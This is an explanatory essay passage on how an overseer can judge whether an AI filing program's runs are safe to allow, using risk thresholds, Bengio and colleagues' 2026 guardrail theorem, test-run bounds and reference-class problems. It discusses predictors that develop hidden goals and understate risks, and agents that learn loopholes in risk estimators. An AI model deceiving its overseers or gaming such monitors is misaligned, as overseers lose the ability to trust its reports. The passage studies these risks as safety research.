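*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more precise rule, under which a guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least α compared with withholding it. This α is different from the one in the 2024 paper. If withholding the answer makes harm impossible, the log-odds of harm are minus infinity, so the paper replaces very small probabilities with a fixed minimum. With a minimum of 1 in a million,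 the filing program's threshold of 1/1,000 corresponds to an α of about 6.9.

The rule assumes that withholding is the safe option. It would need changes for a program that backs up hospital records, where a delay could be worse than a misplaced file. The 2026 paper also sets a separate limit on the risk from the whole deployment, because the risks from many individually acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable total. It does not specify how to divide that limit among the answers.

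The paper also shows how to use an estimate that is within δ of the exact Bayesian probability. If the estimate is below 0.001 − δ, the exact probability is below 0.001. With δ = 0.0004, the overseer could let a run proceed if the estimate was below 0.0006. With a δ of 0.001 or more, no estimate would be low enough. More computation should reduce δ, but the paper doesn't calculate δ for a given amount of computation, so the overseer would have to measure it.

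Its main theorem addresses the danger that the predictor itself develops hidden goals and understates risks to achieve them. The theorem shows that the probability of training such a predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar accuracy, and the second is the largest factor by which training can increase this share. Bengio and colleagues argue that the product is small but acknowledge that neither number can be computed directly in practice.

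One of the paper's examples is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to make 10,000 dangerous errors to cause a certain harm. If the errors were independent and each had a 1 in 100 chance of happening, the chance of all of them happening would be 10^−20,000. The paper notes that the theorem doesn't assume independence. If a single flaw caused all the errors, the chance could be as high as 1 in 100.

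The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, which are the main problem for the filing program's overseer. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists one-off honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, and larger systems built on the predictor as outside the safety case. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, researchers were still building the system in November 2026.

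### Are these credences good enough to act on?

If 7,500 test runs on random requests produce no violations, they give an upper bound of about 0.0004 on the average violation rate over such requests. This bound doesn't apply to today's request in particular, but it supports a decision because the average determines the overseer's total loss over many runs. A logical inductor's credence of 0.0004 in a violation on today's request is no reason to let the run proceed, since changing its credences on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. Critics who object that nothing supports a credence about a single program in finite time are therefore right about logical inductors. Their objection is much weaker against the bound from test runs than against the single claim that no run ever breaks the rule.

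Critics also say that a credence depends on which group of cases the overseer compares the run with. Suppose 0.05% of all requests lead to a violation, 0.3% of those with a relative path do, and 0.02% of those with a relative path from the accounting department do. If a request belongs to all three groups, the overseer should allow it based on the first or third rate but hold it based on the second. The narrowest group is usually best if there is enough data. But after only 400 test runs from that group, all without a violation, the upper bound on its rate would be about 0.75%, far above the threshold.

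GPT-5's answers about termination have the same problem. It failed on only 1.3% of programs in the largest subcategory but on 15% of the multi-threaded ones. Under the competition's scoring, an answer is worth giving only if its chance of being wrong is below 1 in 17, or 5.9%, even with a valid witness. So an overseer might accept GPT-5's answer until it noticed that the program was multi-threaded. (Most of those failures were wrong answers of "does not terminate", so its "terminates" answers may still be reliable.)

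Reading the code helps the overseer choose the group. If the filing program never uses the sender's department, the department can't affect what happens to a given request. Accounting's requests must be safer because of something else about them, such as shorter file names, and the overseer should group requests by that instead. The code may use thousands of features, so reading it doesn't fully solve the problem, but it rules out many arbitrary choices.

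The critics' best argument is that credences are least reliable for rare disasters. As a violation gets worse, the threshold falls and the overseer needs more evidence. With a loss of 1,000, about 3,000 clean runs bring the 95% upper bound on the violation's probability down to the threshold, but with a loss of a billion, it takes about 3 billion. A calculation from the code could give a much lower probability without any test runs. But if the calculation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, and an error could hide a violation that is certain to happen, the overseer's credence can't go much below 1 in 10,000. That is low enough when the risk is misplaced files but much too high when it is a catastrophe. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares AI with aviation, where the standard for catastrophic failure is less than one in a billion flight hours, and says we are still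 far from being able to quantify AI risks so precisely.

Defenders of these methods reply that every overseer already acts on such credences. An overseer that minimises expected loss lets a run proceed only if its credence in a violation is below 0.001, and holds the run only if its credence is above that. This is true, but it doesn't show that any particular method gives good credences. The filing program's overseer can also hold every run without any view about how likely a violation is, because holding limits the worst-case loss to 1. A method is useful only if it loses less than this, as path counting does by reducing the loss to 0.002 per run.

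A decision only requires knowing which side of the threshold a credence is on. If the overseer's estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, it could still allow runs below 0.0001 and hold all the others. This is more useful when more credences are that low. Path counting gives 99.8% of requests a credence of exactly 0, so the overseer can hold all the unclear ones and lose very little. If every request had a credence between 0.0005 and 0.002, rough estimates wouldn't help the overseer choose, but a wrong choice would lose at most 1 more per run than the right one.

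This defence assumes that large errors are rare. Bengio and colleagues leave open the problem of ensuring that an agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. A developer can also select for such loopholes unintentionally, by keeping whichever version of the filing program gets the lowest risk estimate. Even a hundredfold safety margin may then be too small.
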